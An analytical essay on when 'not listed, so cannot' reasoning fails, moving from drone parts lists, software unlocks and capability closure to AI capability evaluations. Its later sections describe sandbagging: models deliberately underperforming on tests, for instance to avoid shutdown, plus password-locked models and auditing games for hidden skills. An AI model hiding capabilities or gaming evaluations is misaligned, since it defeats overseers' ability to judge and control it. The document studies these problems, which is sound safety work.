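Closed-world reasoning works well for a passenger list. If the gate staff enter each person's name before letting them board, anyone not on the list is not on the plane, except for a rare stowaway. Closed-world reasoning can work as well for a sealed drone's parts list. Two technicians open every compartment, write down what they find, and close it with a seal that breaks if anyone opens it again. As long as the seals are intact, any part missing from the list is not in the drone.

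In both cases the people who keep the list control what it describes. Reiter says the same of flight schedules, which airlines design for closed-world use. An airline's flight exists because the airline scheduled it, so a flight missing from the airline's own schedule is very probably not running. Capabilities, however, do not depend on being listed, so the drone can follow people whether or not the company includes that ability in its inventory. Even the sealed parts list is complete only for parts. The sealed drone may have a camera, satellite positioning and an autopilot, all properly listed, and still have an ability nobody has thought of, such as following a beacon.

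The absence of a fact can also be informative if someone would have mentioned it had it been true. In an example from artint.info, a reader may conclude that a holiday resort is not next to a beach because whoever supplied the information would have mentioned the beach. This inference is sound because resorts like to advertise beaches. A company selling survey drones has no similar wish to advertise that they are good for stalking, and the engineers who wrote the inventory may never have been asked to consider that use.

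The closed-world default, "not listed, so no", is much less reliable for the functions in an assurance case than for functions picked at random. It would nearly always be right about a random function, because a given machine cannot do most things. The drone, for example, cannot make coffee, dig a well or translate Finnish. But a function is included in an assurance case because someone saw a reason to worry about it, usually that the machine already has several of the parts it would need.

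The same question arises in engineers' modelling tools. SysML v2, a language for describing the parts, attributes and connections of engineered systems, is built on a more basic language called KerML, which uses the open-world assumption. In *Support for Closed World Assumption for type checking and queries is needed*, an issue filed with the body that maintains the standard, Noguchi (2025) of the Aerospace Corporation reports that most people who build and use such models expect the closed world. In one of his examples, users who query for all parts with a certain kind of attribute expect a list of the parts for which someone has specified it. Under the open-world assumption, any other part might also have the attribute without anyone having specified it yet, and users "will almost never want these to be included". In his other example, a modeller feeds one type of item into a port meant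 for another type. Users expect an error, but under the open-world assumption the item could be of both types.

Noguchi asks for the specification to explain the difference, and for a standard way to choose the closed world, ideally as the default. He also suggests that users may want separate settings for type checking and queries. The issue was still open when last updated in December 2025. It is only one engineer's account of what his colleagues expect, but the expectation is plausible.

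His proposal seems right for everyday work, since an engineer looking for the parts with a radio receiver doesn't want a list of every part in the aircraft. But a safety engineer may run the same query to show that no part has a radio receiver. In a closed-world tool, an empty result could mean that someone checked every part and found no receiver, or that nobody filled in the field. If closed-world queries become the default, it would help if the tool could also list the parts for which the model doesn't record whether they have a receiver.

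## How software changes what a system can do

Suppose the drone company closes every gap in its records. In March an inspector copies the drone's memory, checks everything connected to it, and correctly concludes that the drone as it stands cannot follow a person. In June the drone follows someone across a field because somebody has changed its software, without replacing any parts.

A claim that a system cannot do something is always about some set of configurations C. If the company's C contained only the March configuration, its claim is still true in June but no longer covers the drone that customers are flying. If C also contained the June configuration, the claim was already false in March, even though the drone had not yet followed anyone. In everyday speech, people would say that the claim was true and became false. This can happen in four ways without any change to the drone's own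 hardware: somebody can switch on a dormant function, lift a limit that software imposed, install a new program, or connect the drone to another device that supplies what it lacked.

### Dormant functions and software limits

In February 2019, Google told owners of Nest Secure, a home alarm system, that they could now use it to talk to Google Assistant. As Fortune (2019) reported, this meant that the device had a microphone, which its published specifications did not mention. Google said that it had never intended the microphone to be a secret and that omitting it from the specifications was an error.

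Before that, an owner might have reasoned that the alarm could not overhear a conversation because it had no microphone. The owner would have been relying on completeness of parts, which was somewhat reasonable because companies usually mention a microphone as a selling point. But the list of parts omitted the microphone, and a new software feature was enough to make that omission matter.

A software limit holds back something the machine can already do. Tesla once sold versions of its Model S and Model X with a 75 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery pack and software that let the driver use only part of it. Korosec (2017), in *Why Tesla Was Right to Extend Its Cars’ Battery Life During Irma*, explains that this let Tesla offer a more affordable car, whose owner could pay to unlock the rest of the battery at any time. The upgrade cost between $4,500 and $9,000, according to Electrek's *Tesla remotely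 extends range of vehicles for free in Florida*.

In September 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, an owner in a mandatory evacuation zone asked Tesla for the extra range. Tesla agreed, then unlocked it in other cars in the region whose owners hadn't asked. Most of those owners found out when they started their cars. *How Tesla Is Helping Florida Drivers Escape Hurricane Irma* (Morris, 2017) reported on 10 September that Tesla had confirmed the change and that it would last through 16 September.

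A car limited to 60 kWh gained 15 kWh, a quarter more energy. Morris puts the added range at about 30 miles and Electrek at 30 to 40. DW's *Tesla hits storm over Irma-fleeing software upgrade* gives a total range of about 230 miles for a Model S at highway speed with the air conditioning on. Morris also includes cars sold as 70 kWh versions, while Electrek and Korosec mention only the 60 kWh ones.

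Tesla never claimed that these cars could not go further, so no actual assurance case failed. But suppose a car-hire firm had argued that its Model S 60 could not drive 220 miles on one charge because it had a 60 kWh battery. The firm's parts list would have been incomplete, because it left out 15 kWh of battery. If the firm had recorded the 75 kWh pack and the software limit, its parts list would have been correct, but it would have had to claim that its list of possible configurations was complete. That list might also have been incomplete, because the firm might have assumed that the car would stay limited until the firm paid for the upgrade, when Tesla could unlock it on its own.

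The answer also depends on the budget. With $9,000 to spend, the firm could have had a car with the longer range all along. With nothing to spend, it could have had one on 10 September, but not on 1 September or after the offer ended. The hardware limited the range throughout, because no update could have drawn more energy from the pack than its cells held.

A less happy example comes from Nvidia, which makes graphics processors. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that the company wanted to sell to gamers. Miners earn money by having computers repeat a calculation a huge number of times, which graphics cards do well. On 18 February, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced Nvidia's remedy for a new card, the RTX 3060. The card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect mining of the cryptocurrency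 Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about 50%.

Nvidia presented this limit as secure before the card went on sale on 25 February. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company at first said that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter". It then issued a more careful statement: "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver." It cited a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software.

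Nvidia accidentally removed the GeForce RTX 3060's limit on cryptocurrency mining less than three weeks after the card's launch. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported on 16 March that a new driver for developers and Windows testers lacked part of the limiting code. Two hardware news sites had found that the card mined at full speed with this driver. The card accepted the driver because it was a genuine Nvidia release with a valid signature. Nvidia confirmed that the release included code meant for internal development, and withdrew the driver.

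By then many people had copies, and the driver had no expiry date, so Smith expected miners to be able to use it indefinitely. The damage was only partial because the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners prefer Linux, and because some of Nvidia's other checks still worked.

In this case completeness of routes failed. Nvidia had considered how users might remove the limit, but the list of ways it could disappear did not include a mistake by Nvidia. The company's careful statement may still have been true, since no end user had removed the limit. But gamers wanted to know whether miners could use the card at full speed, and the answer didn't depend on who had removed the limit.

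It was also wrong to say that the card itself could not mine at full speed. The chip had that capability when it left the factory, and Nvidia had evidence only that something prevented the chip from using it. A limit that fails may also be hard to restore. Tesla could end its temporary release because it still controlled the software in the cars, but Nvidia could not recall the copies of its driver.

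### New programs on general-purpose hardware

On 12 September 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first over-the-counter hearing aid software. Once installed and adjusted to the user's hearing, it lets compatible AirPods Pro headphones serve as a hearing aid for adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. AARP's *FDA Approves Software to Turn Some AirPods Into Hearing Aids* (2024) explains that the function would come as a software update to the AirPods Pro 2, a $249 model that people were using for music and phone calls. A complete list of the headphones' functions that summer would not have included this one.

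Wuebbling similarly notes that Nvidia's products are programmable and that users keep discovering new uses for them. His examples include weather simulation, gene sequencing and robotics, as well as the cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia was trying to discourage.

The theory behind this dates from 1936, when Alan Turing described a single machine that can imitate every other computing machine. It takes a program p, which describes the machine to imitate, and an input x:

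U(p, x) = the result of running p on x.

Apart from its finite memory, an ordinary processor is a machine of this kind. If it accepts arbitrary programs, it can compute anything that any other computer can, regardless of what it was designed for, as long as the computation fits into the available memory and time. A list of its functions covers only the programs that people have written for it so far.

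An inability claim about such a machine must therefore rest on its inputs and outputs, its resources, or access to it, rather than on its current programs.

Limits on inputs and outputs are often the firmest. Suppose the drone's onboard computer accepts any program, but the drone has a light meter instead of a camera. The meter gives a single number for the brightness of the whole scene, and no program can work out from that number where a walker is. This argument covers even programs that nobody has written yet, but it requires a complete list of inputs. A radio receiver that picks up the beacon in the walker's bag would supply the missing information, and the Nest microphone shows how easily an input can be left off a list.

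Resource limits need more careful analysis. Suppose the drone has its camera back, the best known tracking program needs 2 billion operations per picture, and the drone's processor performs 1 billion per second. The drone can process one picture every two seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time, so the drone can still track them if its camera sees an area 20 metres wide. On a processor 100 times slower, each picture would take 200 seconds, and the person would walk 280 metres before the next one.

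So the drone with the slow processor cannot run this program fast enough to follow anyone. To show that no program would let it do so, the company would need to prove that none can do the task with far fewer operations. Computer scientists can prove useful minimums of this kind for few practical tasks, and better programs appear often. A claim that a system lacks the processing power for a task therefore needs a wide margin and ideally an expiry date. Limits on energy or weight, like the battery limit described earlier, are easier to defend because an engineer can measure them.

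Restricting access limits who can install programs. This can be very effective, but it doesn't change what the machine can do, so it supports a control argument rather than an inability argument. Nvidia's signature checks restricted access to the card in this way, but they did not stop a driver that Nvidia had signed.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

The drone company might want to let customers install their own programs after screening each one. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no screening program can correctly determine, for every submitted program, whether it would make the drone follow people.

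Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning how its outputs depend on its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses a result of Turing's, that no algorithm can decide for every program q and input x whether q ever finishes when it runs on x. Let P be the property of producing, for some input, steering commands that follow a person. Let t be a tracking program, which has P. A program that never produces any output lacks P. Now take any q and x, and write a new program r that does the following:

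1. Run q on x and throw away the result.
2. Then do whatever t does.

If q finishes, r then behaves exactly like t, so r has P. If q runs forever, r never reaches its second step and produces no output, so it lacks P. A perfect screening program could therefore determine whether q finishes by examining r. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine this for every q and x, so no perfect screening program exists. The same construction works for any other property of this kind. If the silent program has the property, the roles of "has P" and "lacks P" are swapped.

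Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, because the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs. If a program is 50 lines long and only stores pictures with the time at which the drone took them, an engineer can prove that it never sends a steering command. The proof applies only to that version of the program, which is one reason approvals often name a specific version.

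Screening is also possible if the screener may answer "unknown". The company can accept only programs that its tool proves don't follow people. It will reject some harmless programs, including some that a better tool would have accepted. But if the tool's proofs are sound, no tracking program gets in. The company can reject fewer harmless programs by requiring customers to write in a restricted language that makes proofs easier, such as one with no command for steering.

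The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. A tool can easily decide whether a program is longer than 1,000 lines or contains a certain instruction. Screeners often look for features of this kind. Nvidia's driver, for example, looked for what Wuebbling called "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm. This method can work well on familiar programs, but it may miss a program that does the same job in an unfamiliar way.

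The theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real machine with a fixed memory and no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so a checker could in principle settle any question about it by going through its states. This rarely helps in practice, because even 1,024 bytes of memory have 2 to the power of 8,192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

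Rice's theorem limits what the company can find out about programs that customers submit, while universality makes it likely that a tracking program for the drone's onboard computer exists. Even a perfect screener would not justify an inability claim that covers every program, because screening only controls which programs are accepted.

### When two safe systems are unsafe together

The laptop in the earlier sections could make the drone follow someone without anybody installing anything on the drone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a way to calculate such effects. It focuses mainly on AI agents because developers assemble them from many tools and services. Spera works for Minerva CQ, a company that has filed a provisional patent on the methods.

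The model consists of a set of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule S → T, where S and T are sets of capabilities, means that a system with everything in S also gets everything in T. This structure is a directed hypergraph, which differs from an ordinary graph in that an arrow can start from several points at once.

The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that a system can reach if it starts with A. The calculation is short:

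C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with every T for which there is a rule S → T with S ⊆ Cᵢ.

The computation of cl(A) stops when a round adds nothing new. Every earlier round adds at least one capability, so with n capabilities there are at most n such rounds. Spera counts A as safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F, the set of forbidden capabilities.

Take the drone and a laptop, and let following a walker be the only forbidden capability. The drone starts with "pictures" (it transmits what its camera sees) and "steering" (it obeys flight commands that arrive by radio). The laptop starts with "detection" (software that finds people in pictures) and "transmitter" (a radio that can send commands). There are three rules:

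1. pictures, detection → position
2. position, transmitter → corrections
3. corrections, steering → follow

"Position" means knowing where the walker is in the picture, and "corrections" means sending commands that would bring the walker back to the middle.

For the drone alone, rule 1 lacks detection, rule 2 lacks both of its inputs, and rule 3 lacks corrections. No rule applies, so the closure is just pictures and steering, and the drone is safe. For the laptop alone, rule 1 lacks pictures, rule 2 lacks position and rule 3 lacks both inputs. The laptop is safe too. For the two together, the calculation goes differently:

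| Round | Rule that applies | What the system has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | pictures, steering, detection, transmitter |
| 1 | Rule 1 | The same, plus position |
| 2 | Rule 2 | The same, plus corrections |
| 3 | Rule 3 | The same, plus follow |
| 4 | Nothing new | No change, so the calculation stops |

The combined closure contains "follow", so combining two safe systems has produced an unsafe one. Spera's proof uses a smaller example with two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, that are each safe alone. A single rule turns the two together into a forbidden f, so a system with both is unsafe.

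Two devices that are safe alone can be unsafe together only if some rules need several inputs. If every rule needed only one, any forbidden capability would follow, through a chain of rules, from a single starting capability that belongs to one of the devices. That device would already be unsafe alone, so checking each device separately would be enough.

Spera reports that rules with several inputs are common in AI agents. At least one appeared in 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. The count for one benchmark relies on an automated procedure that people checked on a 10% sample, and replications on two more benchmarks were still pending. The figure measures how often tools depend on each other and provides very little evidence about how often the result is dangerous.

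As Spera acknowledges, security researchers have long known the central observation, that an attacker can combine several harmless permissions into a harmful one. The model adds a calculation that takes little computing power, so a company can repeat it whenever it connects a new tool. Connecting a tool can change the result from "safe" to "unsafe", but removing one never does, because every subset of a safe set is safe.

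Some of the paper's other claims are wrong. One is that capabilities have diminishing returns, so that adding a capability to a larger set never yields more capabilities than adding it to a smaller one. Spera's own example refutes this. Adding u₂ to nothing yields one capability, but adding it to u₁ yields two, u₂ and f. The mistake would matter to a tester because, even if adding tools one at a time to a bare system has had little effect so far, the next tool may still have a large one.

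### The rules that nobody wrote down

Spera's rules have the same form as the Horn rules in the previous section, and the closure is the set of statements that a computer can prove from them. So calling a system safe because "follow" is not in its closure relies on Reiter's closed-world assumption.

To see how this goes wrong, suppose the company deletes the detection software from the laptop, but the laptop has a radio receiver that picks up the walker's beacon. The combined system starts with pictures, steering, transmitter and "beacon signal". Rule 1 lacks detection, so there is no position and there are no corrections. The calculation stops at once, and the verdict is "safe". Now somebody adds a fourth rule:

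4. beacon signal, transmitter → corrections

Rule 4 supplies corrections in the first round, rule 3 supplies "follow" in the second, and the verdict is "unsafe". Neither device has changed, and the calculation was correct both times, given the rules available.

The two verdicts differ in how well they survive. If R is a list of rules and R′ contains all of them and perhaps more, then

cl(A) under R ⊆ cl(A) under R′.

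Adding to the list can only enlarge the closure. So if the calculation finds a route to the forbidden capability, and the rules it used are correct, nothing learned later about other rules will overturn that result. But a verdict of "safe" also requires that no parts or routes are missing.

The model also cannot represent a shared limit such as the drone's battery, because its rules only add capabilities based on what a system already has. It can therefore also err on the side of caution by overestimating what a system can do. For example, a laptop might have enough memory to detect people or send commands but not to do both at once, and the calculation would still count both.

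A companion paper on customer-service agents, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), proposes learning the rules from logs of past sessions. It acknowledges that rare combinations, which it considers the most likely to be dangerous, "may require targeted probing". For example, if a combination occurs in one session out of 100,000 and the company has logs of 50,000 sessions, there is about a 61% chance that the logs don't contain it. The logs also won't contain a combination that staff have always avoided because it seemed risky.

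The companion paper's worked example shows that people can go wrong even with a complete list of rules. It describes a telephone company with 12 capabilities, 6 rules and several AI agents. One of the forbidden capabilities is exporting customers' account data in bulk. Three of the rules matter here:

- An agent that can classify a customer's request can read billing history.
- An agent that can classify requests and look up customer records can read payment details.
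- An agent that can read billing history and payment details can export account data in bulk.

The paper presents its billing, service and payment agents as safe individually, and only the combination of billing and payment as unsafe. But all three agents can classify requests and look up records. Each can therefore read both billing history and payment details by the first two rules, and export the data by the third, without the other agents. This makes classifying requests and looking up records a dangerous combination, but it is missing from the list of such combinations that the paper calls complete. Running the closure calculation on each agent would have exposed the mistake.

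Spera's main paper gives reviewers another list of capabilities, those that would safely extend what a system can do if added. It claims that the list includes every safe addition, but the list is drawn only from rules that still need exactly one input. For the drone alone, the list includes detection, the only input rule 1 still needs, but omits the transmitter because rule 2 needs both the transmitter and position. Adding a transmitter is still safe in Spera's sense and brings the drone closer to following people, so a reviewer who watched only for capabilities on the list would miss it.

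A company can look for missing rules more systematically by asking about every combination of the capabilities it has listed. The telephone company's 12 capabilities form 66 pairs, which a few people could discuss in a day or two. With 100 capabilities there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so the company would have to set priorities. This would be worth doing because it makes people consider combinations that nobody has tried, but it only covers capabilities that somebody has named. A team that went through every pair and triple in the first list for the drone and the laptop would have missed the beacon, because it was not on the list.

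## What a failed capability test shows about an AI model

The drone company can at least list its drone's parts and programs, but the developer of a large language model has nothing comparable to inspect, because training produces billions of numbers and nobody can yet read off from them everything the model can do. Developers can sometimes rule out a function without testing. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) notes that the design and training data of GPT-2, an early text model, are enough to show that it cannot process audio. For most functions, though, developers have to give the model tasks and see how it does.

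A low score then becomes the main evidence that the model cannot do something dangerous. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI companies implicitly rely on low scores to justify their releases. This reasoning has several steps, and each can be wrong, although a model that fails a biology quiz does seem unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon.

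### From failed tasks to a missing capability

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot help an amateur break into company networks. It cannot let the model loose on real companies, so it uses proxy tasks, which are test tasks whose results stand in for the real capability. For hacking, these are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. The model fails almost all of them. To conclude that it lacks the capability, the developer needs four premises:

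- The tasks represent the capability, so a model that could give the real help would pass them.
- Elicitation was strong enough. (Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, by prompting, tools, added software or further training.)
- The model did not underperform on purpose.
- Later users will not get more out of the model than the testers did.

Goemans and colleagues ask for proxy tasks on which performance correlates with the real capability. Correlation isn't quite enough for an inability claim, because failing the tasks shows that a model lacks the capability only if every model with the capability would pass them. A burglar who can open most doors in town might fail a written exam on locks, even if burglars usually do better on such exams than other people.

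Real attackers can also search thousands of companies for the one with the weakest defences, while a test usually sets a single target. The test is harder than a real attack in this respect, so failing it is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability. Goemans and colleagues also mention that skills can interact, so separate scores may not reflect what a model could do by combining them, and that commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

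A model can also score below its ability. Goemans and colleagues call this prosaic underelicitation when the testers didn't work hard enough, and sandbagging when the model underperforms for strategic reasons, such as avoiding a shutdown. Testers can fix underelicitation with more effort. The strictest standard Goemans and colleagues give is to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the gains level off and the model no longer fails for accidental reasons. More effort may not help if the model is sandbagging.

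How much a failed test should lower the estimated chance that a model has a capability depends on how often a capable model would also fail. Suppose an expert initially puts that chance at 30% and is certain that a model without the capability would fail. If a capable model would fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to about 2%. If a capable model would fail half the time because the testers used poor prompts, the estimate falls only to about 18%. If a capable model would always fail, the estimate stays at 30%.

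### What zero successes establish

Suppose testers run the model 300 times on a hacking task and it never succeeds. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, because if the rate were higher, more than 95% of such test series would include at least one success. For n trials without a success, the bound is approximately 3/n.

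If a model fails all 300 trials of a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 1%. At that rate, a user with 300 independent tries has about a 95% chance of at least one success, because the bound is defined as the rate at which 300 trials produce a success 95% of the time. A test without a success therefore can never rule out, at this confidence level, that someone who tries as often as the testers did will probably succeed. The true rate may be zero, but the test doesn't establish this. To show with the same confidence that a user with 300 tries has at most a 1% chance of success, the testers would need about 89,000 trials without a success.

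Extra tries help a user most if he can recognise a success. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) discusses AlphaCode, which generates many candidate programs for each coding problem and discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement. A small AlphaCode model with a million candidates per problem did better than a large one with a thousand, although training the large one took about 100 times as much computing power. A hacker can also tell whether he got in. Someone with a thousand recipes for a chemical, only one of them correct, is much worse off because he can't easily tell which one it is.

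The assumption of independence often fails too. The 300 trials might consist of 30 tasks attempted ten times each. If the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, the repeated attempts add no information, and the testers effectively have only 30 trials. The upper bound on the share of tasks the model can do is then about 9.5%, and this bound applies only to tasks from the same pool.

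These bounds apply only to configurations that the testers tried. Let p₁ be the success rate in the tested configuration and p₂ the rate in another one, where the model also has a web browser. The probability of the test result is (1 − p₁)³⁰⁰, which doesn't depend on p₂, so every value of p₂ from 0 to 1 fits the result equally well. More trials in the first configuration would tighten the bound on p₁ but leave p₂ as uncertain as before.

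Sampling configurations at random is of limited help because the resulting bound applies to the average success rate over all configurations, and a misuser doesn't choose at random. If one configuration in 10,000 always works and the rest never do, 300 random draws will miss it about 97% of the time. Once somebody finds it and posts it online, others can use it too, however low the average success rate is.

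To apply a failed test result to untested configurations, the developer needs a separate argument that those configurations are no more capable than the tested ones. Recent results show that such an argument can be badly wrong.

### One model in two harnesses

A harness is the software that runs a model on a test, passes it each observation and determines what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for one model in two harnesses on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them, and a model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people.

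In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so they don't overflow. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
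|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A tester who had only the Standard harness and tried every reasoning setting would have seen no score above 62.7%. Even within that harness, more reasoning effort didn't reliably raise the score, and "none" scored twice as high as "low". The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting, so a misuser on a tight budget would have had no reason to avoid it.

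ARC Prize's Standard harness is a sensible way to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, but it would be a poor basis for an inability claim. For such a claim, the set of configurations C must include every configuration users can run, and users can run the model with its maker's own memory features.

In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model scored 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and long records were condensed. With these two changes, it also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had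 got past the first.

OpenAI ran this comparison itself and has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion. The single game is perhaps the best warning for anyone writing an inability claim. Several models had failed every level after the first, and an evaluator could easily have taken this as strong evidence that current models couldn't complete those levels.

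People also lose track of the configuration when they pass results on. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the difference in harness.

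Academic papers often omit the configuration. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among papers that evaluated models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether it was on. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. They argue that a capability claim without its elicitation details is really a claim about a testing configuration. They did not rerun the tests, so they cannot tell how many conclusions would change.

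Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small shortfalls compound. If nine aspects of a test, such as the prompt, the tools and the choice of model, each retain 95% of the possible performance, and the effects multiply, the measured performance is only 63% of what is possible. At 90% each, it is 39%. They acknowledge that real effects can overlap or compensate for each other, but a tester who considers each shortfall minor may still greatly underestimate the model's capability.

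### Gains that arrive after the test

Even if testers find the best configuration available at the time, users may find a better one later. In the classic attempt to measure such gains, Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed ways to improve a model after its main training, including tools, better prompts, software that organises the model's work, methods for choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data.

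Improvements on different tests can be compared by converting each into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount C of computing power performs as well with the improvement as an unimproved model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20.

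Most of the improvements raised performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing for GPT-4's training cost around $50 million, 1% of which is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Many people could afford $5,000, though very few organisations could afford to train such a model.

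The survey's figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their methods look good. An improvement in arithmetic also may not help with other tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 are better evidence on this point because they compare a model with itself, though only on puzzle games.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that testers should apply the best available improvements to a model and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is the open-world reading of a test score. It is hard to say how far above that bound the model's true capability might be. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a forum post, mainly concludes that the data are insufficient to predict later gains. It calls for experiments on how well different improvements combine, and for experiments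 that use tests relevant to dangerous capabilities.

Developers try to allow for what misusers might achieve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule that testers should extrapolate from the resources they spend on elicitation to those available to the relevant threat actors. The review supports the rule but calls for details on which resources the company means and how much computing power it uses for fine-tuning. Without those details, outsiders can't check whether the testers extrapolated far enough.

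### Models that hide a skill

Underperformance in ordinary models is hard to study because when a model fails, nobody knows whether it had the skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by building models whose skills they knew. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the skill without the password.

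Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting and possessing a capability. A model exhibits the ability to translate French words if it translates a representative set of them well. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. By this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since there might always be a reasonable prompt that nobody has found.

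The experiments covered writing and criticising code, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and a toy task with simple functions. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance when the answers were long texts, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. In the toy task, fine-tuning recovered the skill even in models that had hidden it from the start of their training, though they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that had learnt to hide it later.

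When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, the locked model often stayed well short of its real ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without showing the model any. This recovered most of the performance on code but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model so rarely produced a correct answer that there was little to reward. These shortfalls matter when testing for dangerous capabilities, because testers may have no expert demonstrations of a novel attack.

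In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test more realistic with two opposing teams. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the other had to work out which ones. After up to 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the investigators classified only one of the five correctly. They missed a model that was hiding a skill and wrongly flagged all three that were not. In a second round of up to 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

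The same study had more encouraging results for elicitation: training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every model that was deliberately underperforming, though training on demonstrations of other tasks did not. Training on the correct demonstration also sometimes improved models that were not deliberately underperforming, so an improvement does not reliably identify the ones that were. This hardly matters for an inability claim, because the developer needs to know how well the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier low score.

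Taylor and colleagues advise caution about this success. They built only ten models, the hidden skills involved questions with clear correct answers, and a model that hides a skill because of its own goals may be harder to unlock than one that researchers trained to hide it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that the locked models in the earlier experiments were so easy to unlock that success with them may show only how weak the locks were.

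The experiments show that testers who rely on reading answers and varying prompts can miss a hidden skill, so a developer who assumes there is none should say what else it did to check. They do not establish that ordinary models hide dangerous skills in tests. Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that the frontier models of 2024 could do so. Taylor and colleagues think that more recent models have many of the prerequisites, such as behaving differently during evaluations, but may still be unlikely to escape basic monitoring.

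### What testing can still support

Fine-tuning a model on the tested task is the strongest answer to the worry that the model has an ability it didn't show, whether by accident or deliberately. Balesni and colleagues give four conditions for this to work. The demonstrations must come from someone at least as capable as the model would be if it tried. They must also suit the model, because a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations may get worse if it is trained on algebraic solutions. The test tasks must closely resemble the training tasks, which is hard to ensure when a task takes many steps. Finally, the model must not be able to resist the training, an ability that may be far beyond current systems. Goemans and colleagues add that a state's hackers may have better private training data than the evaluators.

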